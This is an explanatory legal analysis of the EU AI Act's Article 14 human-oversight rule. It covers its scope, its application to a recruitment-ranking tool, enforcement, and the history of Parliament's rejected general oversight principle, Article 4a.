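# Does the EU AI Act's human oversight rule support a general requirement of human control over AI?

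## The question and the background it needs

The EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission, the EU's executive, describes it on its *AI Act* page as the first comprehensive legal framework for AI anywhere. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its rules take effect in stages. Article 14, "Human oversight", requires that people be able to oversee certain AI systems while they are in use.

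A general requirement of human control over AI would go much further than Article 14. It would legally require humans to keep the power to direct and stop AI, and it would not be limited to listed uses. Whether Article 14 supports such a duty depends partly on the Act's wording and partly on what "human control" and "precedent" mean, since both terms are easy to use in several senses at once.

### How the Act sorts AI by risk

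The Act's definition of an AI system, given in the European Commission's *Article 3* text, covers machine-based systems that operate with varying degrees of autonomy and infer from their input how to generate predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. This includes a great deal of ordinary software, most of which is subject to almost no duties because the duties grow with the risk. At the highest level of risk, the Act bans nine practices, including social scoring and emotion recognition in workplaces. At the lowest level, which includes spam filters and product recommendations, it requires little beyond measures to build staff's understanding of AI, according to a National Law Review guide for company leaders. Systems in a middle tier are subject to disclosure duties. For example, a company that runs a chatbot must let users know that they are dealing with AI.

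Article 14 applies to the remaining tier, high-risk AI systems, which is subject to most of the Act's obligations. The Act identifies these systems through two lists. Annex III lists sensitive uses, including recruitment, credit scoring, education, critical infrastructure, law enforcement, migration and the administration of justice. Annex I lists EU product laws, such as those on medical devices, toys and lifts. An AI system falls under Annex I if it is such a product, or a safety component of one, and the product requires third-party assessment.

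Both lists have unclear boundaries. Under Article 6(3), a system in an Annex III area is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm to people's health, safety or rights. According to Legal 500's *AI In HR* (2026), classification under the Commission's draft guidance depends on how much a system actually influences an employment decision, so a recruitment tool can be high-risk even if a manager formally makes the final decision. For products, a component that only adds convenience or efficiency has no safety function, but it still counts as a safety component if its failure would endanger people or property.

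A separate chapter of the Act covers general-purpose AI models, which can do many kinds of task and are used in chatbots and many other applications. Their developers must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Further duties, including model evaluations and incident reporting, apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. *Human oversight of AI systems*, a legal commentary from In Principle, points out that Article 14 does not apply to models. If a company builds a recruitment tool on a general-purpose model, Article 14 covers the tool but not the model.

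The Act also divides duties by role. Under its definition, as reproduced by Germany's Bundesnetzagentur, a provider develops an AI system or has one developed, then markets it or puts it into use under its own name, whether or not anyone pays for it. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority, other than for personal, non-professional purposes. A software house that sells a CV-ranking tool is a provider, and a supermarket chain that ranks applicants with it is a deployer. The chain would also become a provider if it put its own brand on the tool or substantially modified it. Either can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover for breaching the high-risk rules.

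### What Article 14 requires, and from when

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that human beings can effectively oversee them while they are in use. The people a deployer assigns to this task must be able, as far as appropriate and proportionate, to understand the system's limits, monitor it, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. The rule applies from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to the products under Annex I.

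Both dates are later than the ones in the original Act, under which the high-risk rules were to start in August 2026 for listed uses and in August 2027 for products. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed the dates and entered into force on 27 July 2026. The legislators gave their reasons in the recitals, the numbered explanations that precede the articles of an EU law: technical standards were late, member states had been slow to set up their authorities, and companies faced higher costs than expected. The new dates do not depend on whether the standards are ready. They had not changed again by 20 November 2026, when Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) advised companies not to plan on a further extension.

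The Omnibus did not change the wording of Article 14. The consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page marks new and amended passages, and there are none in this article. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, the legal scholar Raposo (2026) criticises the Omnibus as a whole for changing too little. She considers the Act's demands on high-risk systems excessive and calls the changes "more cosmetic than real".

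That judgment fits the text of Article 14 better than it fits the article's reach, which did shrink at several points:

- Systems already on the market before the relevant date stay outside the high-risk rules until their design changes significantly. The test goes by type and model, so one unit sold in time is enough. A provider could launch a recruitment tool in November 2027 and go on selling it to private employers for years without Article 14 ever applying, provided the design stays the same. Where public authorities are the intended users, providers and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030.
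- A new Article 2(13) allows the Commission to limit Articles 9 to 15, and so Article 14 too, for AI in regulated products. It may do so only where the product law protects people at least as well and the overall level of protection does not fall.
- Machinery has left the part of Annex I to which the high-risk requirements apply directly. The Commission must instead write corresponding requirements into the EU's machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028.

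Article 14 does not apply until December 2027. Other parts of the Act already apply, including most of the bans (since February 2025), the duties on general-purpose models (since August 2025) and the transparency rules (since August 2026).

### What "human control" can mean

The narrowest sense of human control is control over one decision. A loan officer has it if they can override a credit score and approve the applicant. Control over one system is the power to monitor, adjust or shut down the software that produces all the scores. A bank can have this power even if nobody looks at individual applications. Control over the course of AI as a whole is a different kind of control. It concerns which systems people build, how capable and independent they become, and whether a society could change direction if it disliked the result.

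Human control over individual decisions, over AI systems and over the course of AI can each exist without the others. A country might require a human signature on every loan refusal and still have no say over how the technology develops. Or it might control that development closely but let spam filters run for years with nobody checking the messages. Article 14 provides powers of the first two kinds. Overriding an output is control over a decision, and the stop function is control over a system. A general requirement of human control could cover those two levels for all AI, or it could cover the course of AI as well. An argument for the narrower requirement may not support the broader one.

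European policy documents use another set of terms for the human's position, based on the "loop" of a system's repeated decisions. The European Commission's *Building Trust in Human-Centric Artificial Intelligence* (2019) adopted these terms from an expert group that was then drafting ethics guidelines.

Human-in-the-loop means that a system issues no decision without human input. For example, a phone might suggest a reply to a message but send it only if its owner taps the suggestion. The Commission defined the term as human intervention in every decision cycle and added that this "in many cases is neither possible nor desirable".

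With a human on the loop, the system runs by default and a person can step in. For example, adaptive cruise control keeps a car's distance from the vehicle ahead, while the driver watches the road and brakes if something looks wrong. The Commission's definition also counts interventions at the design stage.

Human-in-command is the power to decide whether, when and how to use an AI system. In Principle gives the example of an employer whose software decides on pay rises. Nobody reviews the individual decisions. The people in charge check only that the overall results meet a chosen standard of parity, and they can stop using the software. The Commission's definition also covers a system's wider economic and social impact, which comes close to covering the course of AI as a whole, but the power it describes is still over one particular system.

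Article 14 requires a human in the loop only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, unless EU or national law considers this disproportionate for policing, migration, border control or asylum. For every other high-risk system, oversight must be proportionate to the risks, the system's autonomy and the context of use, which allows lighter arrangements. The expert group's 2019 guidelines took a similar approach, adding that the less oversight a human can exercise, the more testing and the stricter governance a system needs. The guidelines were meant for all AI systems, a far wider range than Article 14 covers, but they were not binding.

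### What a "precedent" could be

Lawyers usually use "precedent" to mean a court judgment that later courts follow. Article 14 is legislation, so anyone who calls it a precedent for human control over AI must mean something else, and there are at least three possible meanings.

The most ambitious claim is that Article 14 is proof of an existing general principle of EU law. Such a principle is an unwritten rule of constitutional rank that the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, recognises and uses to interpret or review other law. If human control over AI had that status, it would matter well beyond the list of high-risk uses without new legislation, and judges could test other EU laws against it.

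A more modest claim is that Article 14 can guide the interpretation of other rules. The EU's data protection regulation, for instance, gives people a right not to be subject to certain decisions based solely on automated processing. Where the law permits such decisions, the person concerned can in certain cases obtain human intervention. The regulation does not list what the intervening human must be able to do, so a court could draw on Article 14 and conclude that someone who cannot understand or reverse the machine's output is not really intervening. That would clarify what an existing right requires, but it would not create a duty in cases the law does not already cover.

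Legislators can also use Article 14 as a model for other laws, and EU legislators have already done so for machinery and civil aviation. The Commission must write requirements into machinery law that reflect those in the AI Act's section on high-risk systems, which includes Article 14. The Omnibus also obliges the Commission to take that section into account when it makes certain rules on AI safety components in civil aviation. In both cases, the other law again deals with safety-related AI in a particular kind of product. A parliament could copy the rule into a law on all AI, but the duty would then come from the new law.

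### Two readings of the article

One reading takes Article 14 as an expression of human primacy, the principle that human interests and authority take precedence over those of machines, however well the machines perform. In Principle argues that EU lawmakers knew of the objection that people may be unable to oversee machines that exceed their abilities, and still chose "vesting primacy in humans". The commentary attributes this choice to respect for human autonomy, one of the ethical principles in the expert group's guidelines. The Act's recitals refer to those guidelines and to human-centric AI. On this view, the high-risk list identifies where legislators thought a binding duty was most necessary, but the commitment behind the duty extends beyond the list.

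The rival reading treats Article 14 as a product-safety rule for particular uses. The National Law Review compares the Act's treatment of high-risk AI to that of machinery or medical devices. On that comparison, oversight is one of the things that make a product safe enough to sell, along with risk management, accuracy and cybersecurity. Under Article 14(2), oversight aims to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, particularly those that remain after the other requirements have been applied. The recitals to the European Union's amending regulation likewise describe the high-risk requirements as answers to specific risks such as bias, unpredictable behaviour and poor accuracy. On this reading, the list of high-risk uses defines what the rule is about, and the rule need not reflect any wider commitment.

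Whether Article 14 rests on human primacy or is a safety rule may make no difference to the advice a recruitment firm gets about what to build before December 2027. It does matter for a system that makes fewer harmful mistakes alone than with a person supervising it. If the article rests on human primacy, the person should keep the power to overrule that system, but if it is a safety rule, the case for that power depends on whether it still prevents harm.

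## Article 14 applied to a recruitment system

The supermarket chain that ranks job applicants with purchased software is a useful case for testing what Article 14 demands in practice. Suppose the chain advertises 20 trainee posts and receives 2,000 applications. The software scores and ranks them, the chain plans to interview the top 100, and one recruiter oversees the process. At three minutes per application, reading them all would take her 100 hours, or two and a half working weeks. Employers buy such software to avoid that work, so its usefulness to them depends on how much of the work Article 14 still requires.

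The recruiter's presence does not take the tool out of the high-risk category. In its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), the European Commission lists ranking tools among its examples of high-risk recruitment software, according to the legal blog Data Protection Report. The Commission also holds that human involvement "has no effect on the classification of the system as high-risk", because a person who checks the output does not change what the system is for. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the Commission treats human oversight as a requirement for high-risk systems under the Act.

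In borderline cases, the human role may still help a provider show that a tool performs only a narrow procedural or preparatory task, which is one of the grounds for exemption under Article 6(3). Data Protection Report gives CV parsers and interview schedulers as examples of exempt tools, although their providers must still register them. A tool that profiles people can never qualify, and this includes software that scores applicants on their personal characteristics.

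The Commission published the drafts on 19 May 2026 and took comments until 23 June. Even the final version will not be binding. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes that only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, though national authorities are likely to follow the Commission. The drafts also cover only classification. Bollard, King and colleagues (2026) explain in *High Risk AI System Guidance Published* that further guidance on how to comply is still to come. Any answer to how many applications the recruiter must read therefore has to start from the text of Article 14.

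### What the provider must build

Under paragraph 1, the software house must design the tool, including its interface, so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. A bare list of 2,000 names and scores would hardly be enough, because the recruiter could not see what a score was based on or whether the ranking as a whole was flawed.

In recruitment, discrimination is the obvious risk that oversight is meant to reduce under paragraph 2. The provider has to consider both intended use and foreseeable misuse, such as an employer choosing store managers with a tool built for trainees. Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025), in *Better together?*, observe that the Act does not explicitly make human autonomy an aim of oversight, although academic writing and the EU's earlier ethics guidelines often do. The argument made by In Principle that the rule protects autonomy therefore has to rely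 more on the guidelines and the recitals than on paragraph 2.

Paragraph 3 allows two kinds of measure. The provider can build a measure into the tool where technically feasible, such as a lock that holds back all rejection letters until the recruiter releases them. Or it can specify a measure for the employer to carry out, such as a weekly check of randomly chosen rejections. Either kind may be enough, so a provider can leave much of the oversight to its customers. Corrêa and colleagues give this division of duties as one reason the Act only partly secures fair outcomes. They also criticise the Act because it has no provision on the duration of oversight, which would matter to a recruiter with 100 hours of applications to read.

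Paragraph 4 lists what the tool must enable the recruiter to do:

- Understand and monitor the system (4(a)). She should know, for example, that the tool scores foreign diplomas unreliably, and she should be able to notice if the share of women in the top 100 suddenly drops.
- Remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too readily on a machine's output (4(b)). Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), recommends a "forced error" mode for this purpose. In a test environment, the tool deliberately produces some wrong results, and the employer sees whether its staff catch them.
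- Interpret the output correctly (4(c)). AESIA suggests explanations in language suited to the reader, including what would have had to be different for the result to change.
- Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output (4(d)). The recruiter could move the applicant in 1,400th place onto the interview list, or set the ranking aside and read the applications herself.
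- Intervene in the system's operation or bring it to a halt in a safe state (4(e)).

The stop function needs some adaptation here, because ranking software might process all 2,000 applications in under a minute, before anyone could reach a button. A useful stop would block the steps after ranking, leaving the system in a safe state in which no letters go out and every application stays in the queue.

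Recital 73 goes a little further than the article. It calls, where appropriate, for built-in operational constraints that the system cannot override, and for a system that responds to its human operator. The German engineering association VDE writes in *Human oversight for high‑risk AI systems* (2026) that providers "must build in constraints the system cannot override". That overstates the law, because the recital is qualified by "where appropriate" and recitals help to interpret an EU law without creating duties of their own. For a ranking tool, the constraint might be a block on sending letters, which only the recruiter can lift. Such constraints matter more for AI agents, which carry out whole tasks with little supervision.

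### What the employer must do

Article 26 sets out the duties of deployers, in this case the supermarket chain. The European Commission's *Article 26* text requires the chain to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". A recruiter who needs her manager's consent every time she departs from the ranking lacks that authority, even though she has an override button. Support presumably includes time. If the provider's instructions call for 20 hours of checking and the chain allows her one afternoon, it will struggle to show that it has met this duty.

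The chain must also follow the provider's instructions for using the tool, and this duty extends a rule about how the tool is designed to how the chain uses it. Article 14 requires that the recruiter be able to override the ranking, but it does not oblige her to read any applications. But if the provider instructs employers to check 100 randomly chosen rejections, Article 26 requires the chain to have someone check them. The chain can decide how to organise its staff and resources for the task.

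The chain must suspend use of the tool if it has reason to think that the tool may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights even when used as instructed. It must also inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority, the public body that polices products on the market. If the recruiter discovers that the tool marks down everyone who has taken maternity leave, for example, the chain cannot just correct the cases she noticed and keep using the tool.

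Other duties support this kind of monitoring. The chain must keep any of the tool's automatic logs that it controls for at least six months, and ensure that any input data it controls is relevant and sufficiently representative. It must tell applicants that it is using a high-risk system in decisions about them. If the tool also ranks current employees, the chain must inform them and their representatives before using it.

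### How much checking is enough

Two qualifications determine how much of the 100 hours the recruiter can save: paragraph 3 requires measures "commensurate" with the risks, and paragraph 4 requires the listed abilities only "as appropriate and proportionate". Neither phrase comes with a number, and the chain could choose among quite different arrangements:

| Arrangement | Applications read | Time | What the recruiter can still change |
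|---|---|---|---|
| Full review before letters go out | 2,000 | 100 hours | Every decision |
| Selective review before letters go out: the top 100, 200 that the tool flags as uncertain, and 100 drawn at random from the other 1,700 | 400 | 20 hours | The decisions she reads, and the whole ranking if she finds a pattern of errors |
| Audit after letters have gone out: 100 drawn at random | 100 | 5 hours | Later recruitment rounds |

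Selective review can reveal that a system is faulty without helping most of the people it has treated wrongly. Suppose the tool has wrongly rejected 85 (5%) of the 1,700 applicants from whom the recruiter draws her random sample of 100. The sample will include five of them on average, and the chance that it includes none is below 1%, so she will almost certainly learn that something is wrong, provided she recognises an error when she sees one. The other 80 or so will benefit only if she then halts the process and has the ranking redone. If the error rate is 1%, or 17 people, her sample will miss all of them more than one time in three.

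Auditing the rejections afterwards is the hardest of these arrangements to defend. The chain has no pressing need to reject applicants within the hour, and the power to reverse a rejection is of little use once the posts are filled. Selective review probably satisfies the wording of Article 14 if the chain holds back the rejection letters and the recruiter can act on what she finds. Full review lets her change any decision, but if she merely approves the tool's ranking 2,000 times, she has not overseen it effectively.

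AESIA would ask for more, since its guide usually recommends that a person validate each action of a high-risk system, even when the volume is high. In one invented example, software proposes amounts of aid for families, and a public official examines the requests one by one. AESIA does not particularly recommend review after the event, because harm to people's rights may be difficult to undo. That risk is a good reason to hold back the letters until the recruiter has finished, but it does not show that she must read every application. The guide is not binding, and AESIA leaves the choice of arrangement to the deployer.

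A technical standard may eventually settle more of the detail. Once the EU publishes the reference to a standard in its Official Journal, providers that follow it are presumed to comply with the corresponding requirements, as Data Protection Report explains. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are writing these standards for the AI Act. They first planned to cover human oversight in a draft called prEN 18229-1, the number that AESIA and VDE both use. CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* entry for Part 1 now covers only logging, and human oversight has a separate draft, prEN 18229-3.

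*AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), the new draft from the German standards institute DIN, divides oversight measures into retrospective review, intervention triggered by an alert, and continuous monitoring. None of these categories requires a person to approve each output, so the draft fits selective review better than it fits AESIA's usual recommendation. It also has clauses relevant to one recruiter with 2,000 applications, covering overseers' reaction time, overload, testing for automation bias, and cases where nobody can technically intervene in real time.

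DIN released the draft oversight standard on 7 August 2026 for public enquiry until 7 October. A formal vote normally follows, but CEN and CENELEC have decided that delayed AI standards may skip it if the enquiry goes well. Comments from the enquiry then go into the next version, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), so objections to the oversight draft might not change the first edition. CEN-CENELEC reported that the first standard to support the Act, on quality management, was published in July 2026.

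### Individual decisions or whole systems

Paragraph 4(d) offers some support for reading Article 14 as limited to individual decisions, because it requires that the overseer be able to set aside the system's output "in any particular situation". The recruiter uses this power when she keeps one applicant the system would have screened out. If the whole article worked this way, it would be a safeguard for particular cases and have little bearing on control over AI systems.

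The rest of Article 14 is not confined to individual decisions. Paragraph 1 covers the whole system throughout its use. Monitoring under 4(a) includes looking for anomalies, some of which are visible only across many cases. For example, a top 100 with only three women in it would need explaining, even though the rejection of any one woman would prove very little. The stop function in 4(e) affects every application at once, as does the employer's duty to suspend a dangerous system. However, Article 14 has no provision about control over the course of AI as a whole.

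Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, argue that oversight does not require a human to take each decision. They classify human involvement by what would happen without it. A human in the loop is constitutive, which means that the tool cannot send a rejection until the recruiter signs it. A human on the loop is corrective, which means that the recruiter can prevent, change or override a result, but the process can run without her.

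Baum and Laux classify legal human oversight as corrective. They define an overseer as someone who has been systematically prepared to monitor a process and intervene where necessary to reduce its risks substantially, and who is in a position to do so. The overseer stands outside the normal chain of decisions. A human signature is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for oversight. A recruiter who clicks "approve" 2,000 times without thinking is a necessary part of the process but does not oversee it. A well-prepared recruiter who reads 400 applications and can halt the whole process does oversee it, even though the tool settles most cases without her.

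This conclusion follows largely from Baum and Laux's own definition, and they say they do not aim to explain the Act's terms. The text of Article 14 nevertheless supports their conclusion. A power to "reverse" an output makes most sense if the system can produce the output without the overseer, and a stop button is for a process that is already running. Paragraph 4(b) shows that the article also covers tools that only advise a human decision-maker. So Article 14 permits an employer to put a human in the loop, but outside paragraph 5 it does not require one. Other laws may require one, in particular the data protection rules on solely automated decisions.

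The recruiter's role depends on the process. The tool produces the ranking without her, so her role in the ranking is corrective. If no interview invitation goes out until she sends it, her role in the invitations is constitutive. Baum and Laux warn that one person in both roles may lack the distance that oversight requires, because she would be checking a process she is part of. Where a second overseer for each case is impractical, they suggest spreading oversight over several levels. For example, the recruiter could deal with single applications while a separate team at the chain examines the overall results of every recruitment round.

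Timing also affects what corrective control can achieve. Review before the letters go out can still change this year's decisions, and Baum and Laux treat it as a delayed form of live supervision. An audit afterwards can only improve the next round. People can also set limits in advance, for example by preventing the tool from counting gaps in employment against an applicant, and revise those limits with experience. Advance limits alone may not satisfy Article 14, which also requires that people be able to monitor the system and intervene while it is in use.

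If this corrective reading is right, Article 14 could at most support a requirement that humans remain able to intervene in automated decisions, not a rule that humans make all important decisions themselves.

### Two people for a face match

Paragraph 5 does require human confirmation before action, for remote biometric identification. If a stadium operator lawfully uses face recognition to search the crowd for banned fans, it may not turn anyone away until at least two people have separately confirmed the match. Recital 73 makes this requirement easier to meet, since the two people may belong to different organisations and one of them may be the person operating the system. It can also be enough that the system's logs automatically record each check.

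The exception to the two-person rule for policing, migration, border control and asylum needs a basis in EU or national law, so a police officer cannot waive the rule on the spot. Even so, the exception covers public authorities that can arrest or deport someone based on a match.

Where the exception applies, Article 26 and the rest of Article 14 remain in force. Under Article 26, police who use face recognition on recorded footage to search for a suspect generally need authorisation from a judge or an administrative authority, either in advance or within 48 hours, except when they are first identifying a potential suspect on the basis of objective, verifiable facts. The police may never take a decision with adverse legal effects for a person solely on the basis of the system's output, but this rule does not require a second person to check that output.

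Paragraph 5 also supports the corrective reading of the other paragraphs. Legislators could have prohibited any decision without human confirmation, but they did so only for remote biometric identification. The other paragraphs do not require confirmation, so paragraph 5 does more than add a second person to an existing requirement. The draft standard likewise includes a specific provision for technically preventing unreviewed outputs from these biometric systems.

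### Uses outside the rule

Most AI systems fall outside Article 14 because they are not high-risk. The supermarket chain could forecast its sales or draft its advertisements with AI, and the article would not require anyone to be able to oversee or stop the software. According to Data Protection Report, even recruitment software may be exempt if it writes a job description from tasks and qualifications chosen by a recruiter, but not if it works out the necessary qualifications itself from a general description.

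Article 2 of the Act also excludes AI systems that are marketed, put into service or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, however dangerous they may be. Article 14 therefore does not apply to a system that only selects targets for an army. If the same system also serves a civilian purpose, the Act can apply to that use.

The military exclusion is hard to reconcile with reading Article 14 as an expression of general human control, since many people consider such control most necessary for weapons. Corrêa and colleagues note that in 2021 the European Parliament adopted a report insisting on meaningful human control over AI-enabled weapons. But the exclusion does not prove that legislators thought such control unimportant, because the EU treaties leave national security to the member states, which is reason enough for an EU product law not to cover it.

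The Act also excludes AI systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. A second exclusion covers research, testing and development before a system reaches the market or enters service. Article 14 therefore gives nobody the power to monitor or stop a system while it stays in the laboratory. The software house, for example, could test its ranking tool on old applications without complying with Article 14. The second exclusion does not cover tests in real-world conditions, such as a pilot with live applicants.

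### Who can enforce Article 14

Before selling the ranking tool, the provider must assess whether it meets the high-risk requirements and declare that it does. Recruitment software does not need an outside assessor, so the company that wants to sell the tool is the first to judge whether oversight is effective. National market surveillance authorities do most of the enforcement afterwards. They can demand documents, require changes, have a tool withdrawn from the market and impose fines.

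An inspector would have to decide what "effectively" means for one recruiter with 2,000 applications. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes two ways to assess this. With a checklist, the inspector confirms that the recruiter has been trained and warned about automation bias, and that a stop button exists. This is easy to do, but the oversight arrangement could pass even if she never catches an error. The alternative is an experiment in which researchers measure how many faulty rankings recruiters detect and correct while using the tool.

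Experiments come closer than checklists to what Article 14 requires, but they need time and expertise, and results from one workplace may not apply to another. Langer and colleagues suggest combining the two, for instance by running experiments only where a checklist leaves doubt. They also warn that without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could pass as compliant, especially if a company can justify it after the fact.

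A rejected applicant is in a weaker position than the authority. Like anyone with grounds to suspect a breach, she can complain to the market surveillance authority under Article 85. Under Article 86 she can obtain an explanation of the tool's role in the decision and of the decision's main elements, if the decision significantly affects her and she considers that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. Article 14 gives her no right to have a person read her application. The recruiter holds the powers to override and stop the tool, and if she wants a human to reconsider her case, she has to rely on other laws, such as data protection law.

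## The general oversight principle that Parliament proposed

Article 14 lets the supermarket chain forecast its sales with software that nobody can oversee. During the negotiations on the AI Act, the European Parliament proposed a clause, Article 4a, that would have covered this software too. It contained a principle of human agency and oversight for all AI systems, but the adopted Act does not include it. Legislators may have rejected a general requirement of human control, or they may only have moved the principle to a place where it is not binding.

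### From an advisory opinion to a draft law

In May 2017 the European Economic and Social Committee, which represents employers, trade unions and other groups and advises the EU institutions, adopted an opinion on the economic and social consequences of AI. The opinion called for a "human-in-command" approach, in which machines remain machines and people keep control over them at all times. It did not limit this approach to dangerous uses. This is the broadest call for human control in the history of the Act, but the committee's opinions are not binding.

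The Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI, whose members included the committee's rapporteur, Catelijne Muller, developed the idea in its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* of April 2019. The group derived seven requirements from four ethical principles, including respect for human autonomy. The first requirement was "human agency and oversight", followed by technical robustness and safety, privacy and data governance, transparency, non-discrimination and fairness, societal and environmental well-being, and accountability.

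The experts said oversight should keep an AI system from undermining human autonomy and prevent other adverse effects. The guidelines therefore give some support to both readings of Article 14, as an expression of human primacy and as a safety rule.

Parliament first drafted a binding rule on human control in its resolution 2020/2012(INL) of 20 October 2020. Parliament cannot formally propose EU laws, but it can ask the Commission to do so, and the resolution came with a complete draft regulation on the ethics of AI and robotics. Article 7 of the draft required full human oversight at any time. It also required that humans be able to regain full control when needed, including by altering or halting the technology. The word "regain" means that the rule also covers situations in which people have already lost control.

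However, Article 7 applied only to high-risk technologies. The draft also required all AI to respect human dignity, autonomy, safety and fundamental rights, but this duty was more abstract. So even Parliament limited its first strong rule on oversight and control to a list of technologies. Unlike the AI Act's list, this one included autonomous military systems.

The Commission published its own proposal in April 2021. According to recital 5, which the European Parliament (2023) reproduced next to its amendments, the new law would ensure the protection of ethical principles "as specifically requested by the European Parliament". The Commission proposed Article 14 for high-risk systems and voluntary codes of conduct for other systems, but no general article on those principles.

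### How Parliament drafted Article 4a

Parliament's Legal Affairs Committee wanted to put the ethical principles into the law itself. The European Parliament's *Opinion of the Committee on Legal Affairs* (2022) contains a draft Article 4a under which all AI operators "shall respect" six general principles. The committee based them on the expert group's seven requirements but left out accountability. It also wanted to delete the Act's exclusion of purely military AI, which would have given the principles a much wider reach.

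The committee's second paragraph weakened the duty considerably. For high-risk systems, companies would comply with the principles by meeting the Act's detailed requirements. For all other AI systems, the committee only "strongly encouraged" voluntary application through standards and codes of conduct. It is hard to see how operators of those systems could be bound to respect the principles.

When the full Parliament adopted its position on 14 June 2023, it kept the article but softened "shall respect". Article 4a, in Amendment 213, instead required operators to "make their best efforts" to follow the six principles whenever they developed or used AI systems or foundation models. "Foundation models" was Parliament's term for models trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks, roughly what the Act now calls general-purpose AI models.

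The duty would have applied to "all operators falling under this Regulation". Parliament defined operators as providers, deployers, authorised representatives, importers and distributors, so the article would have covered a software company or a supermarket chain, but not a person using a chatbot at home. It would not have covered an army either, because Parliament did not take up the proposal to delete the military exclusion. Laboratory research and testing were also outside the Act's scope, so "all AI systems" meant all systems within that scope.

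Human agency and oversight was the first of the six principles. The definition had two parts:

- AI systems had to be developed and used "as a tool that serves people" and that respects human dignity and personal autonomy.
- They had to function "in a way that can be appropriately controlled and overseen by humans".

Parliament kept the committee's wording for both, as well as its idea of applying the principles through other rules. For high-risk systems, Articles 8 to 15, including Article 14, "translated" the principles into requirements. For foundation models, a separate set of articles did the same. For AI systems in general, operators could apply the principles through rules on transparency and on responsibilities along the supply chain, or through standards, technical specifications and codes of conduct, "without creating new obligations under this Regulation".

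That last phrase leaves the legal effect of Article 4a uncertain. On one reading, the duty to make best efforts was binding, and the phrase only prevented anyone from deriving further duties from the standards and codes. On another, the whole article was a statement of values with no independent legal effect. The words "shall make their best efforts" support the first reading, but if an authority had tried to fine the supermarket chain over its forecasting software, the chain would have used the second as a defence.

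A European Parliament negotiating text from March 2026 reuses the number 4a for an unrelated article on using sensitive personal data to detect and correct bias (European Parliament, 2026).

### Article 4a compared with Article 14

| Element | Article 4a, as Parliament proposed it | Article 14, as adopted |
|---|---|---|
| AI covered | All AI systems within the Act's scope, and foundation models | High-risk AI systems |
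| Who has the duty | Providers, deployers, authorised representatives, importers and distributors | Providers, with matching duties for deployers in Article 26 |
| Standard | Best efforts | Effective oversight, through measures proportionate to the risk |
| Stage | Development and use | Design that allows oversight during use |
| Who oversees | "Humans" | People whom the deployer assigns |
| What they can do | "Appropriately" control and oversee the system | Understand and monitor the system, set aside or reverse its output, and stop it |
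| Purpose | To serve people and respect dignity and autonomy | To prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights |
| Means of compliance | Existing rules, standards and codes, with no new obligations | Requirements that authorities can enforce with fines |

Article 4a was much wider than Article 14, but it required less of each operator. If the chain's forecasting software ordered stock automatically and store managers had no way to correct an order, the chain might have answered under Article 4a that it had looked for software with an override and found none it could afford. Under Article 14, however, if a proportionate override is necessary for effective oversight and the ranking tool lacks one, the tool does not comply, however hard its provider tried.

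The word "controlled" in Article 4a most naturally refers to control over an AI system, because the sentence concerns how such systems function. Parliament did not define the word, and it might suggest something stronger than oversight. But the article's definition of the principle does not reserve decisions to humans or provide for control over the course of AI as a whole, such as a power to decide which systems companies may build or how capable those systems may become.

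Other parts of Parliament's proposal came closer to that wider subject. Another of its six principles included monitoring AI's long-term effects on society and democracy, and its proposed Article 4b promoted education about AI "in view of allowing a democratic control of AI systems". In one proposed recital, Parliament wrote that the Act should address the risks of "delegating control to AI systems". None of these provisions would have given anyone the power to stop or redirect AI development.

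Article 4a would have had its greatest effect on the meaning of Article 14. Its second paragraph treated the high-risk requirements as translations of general principles. This would have made the human-primacy reading much stronger, because a lawyer could have argued from the text of the law that the override and the stop function implement a principle based on dignity and autonomy. The adopted Act has no such article, and Corrêa and colleagues can rightly point out that it does not explicitly make autonomy an aim of oversight.

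The third paragraph would also have required standards bodies to treat the principles as "outcome-based objectives" when writing technical standards for high-risk systems. A standard on oversight would then have had to address whether the recruiter's role respects personal autonomy, as well as whether it catches errors.

### How the clause left the text

Parliament, the Council and the Commission negotiated the Act in trilogues, closed meetings in which the three institutions agree on a common text. They held five political trilogues between June and December 2023. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, had adopted its position in December 2022, and that position contained no article on general principles.

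The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), a presidency note dated 24 November 2023, less than two weeks before the last trilogue, sets out the institutions' texts side by side, with a column for agreed wording. For Article 4a, the Council's column and the column for agreed wording are both empty. The presidency's own column repeats Parliament's text, but this alone does not show that the Council was ready to accept it.

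The rows for Article 4a are marked red, which means its provisions still needed a political decision. Yet the general principles are not among the twelve topics listed in the note for the final trilogue. The list does include foundation models, which Article 4a also covered, so negotiators may have dealt with the article under that topic, although there is no mention of this in the note.

Parliament's proposed Article 4b, on AI literacy, also applied to AI systems whether or not they were high-risk, but it had more success than Article 4a. A further note of 28 November, with the same title, records that the presidency of the Council of the EU had already asked the member states' representatives to confirm agreed lines in Article 4b.

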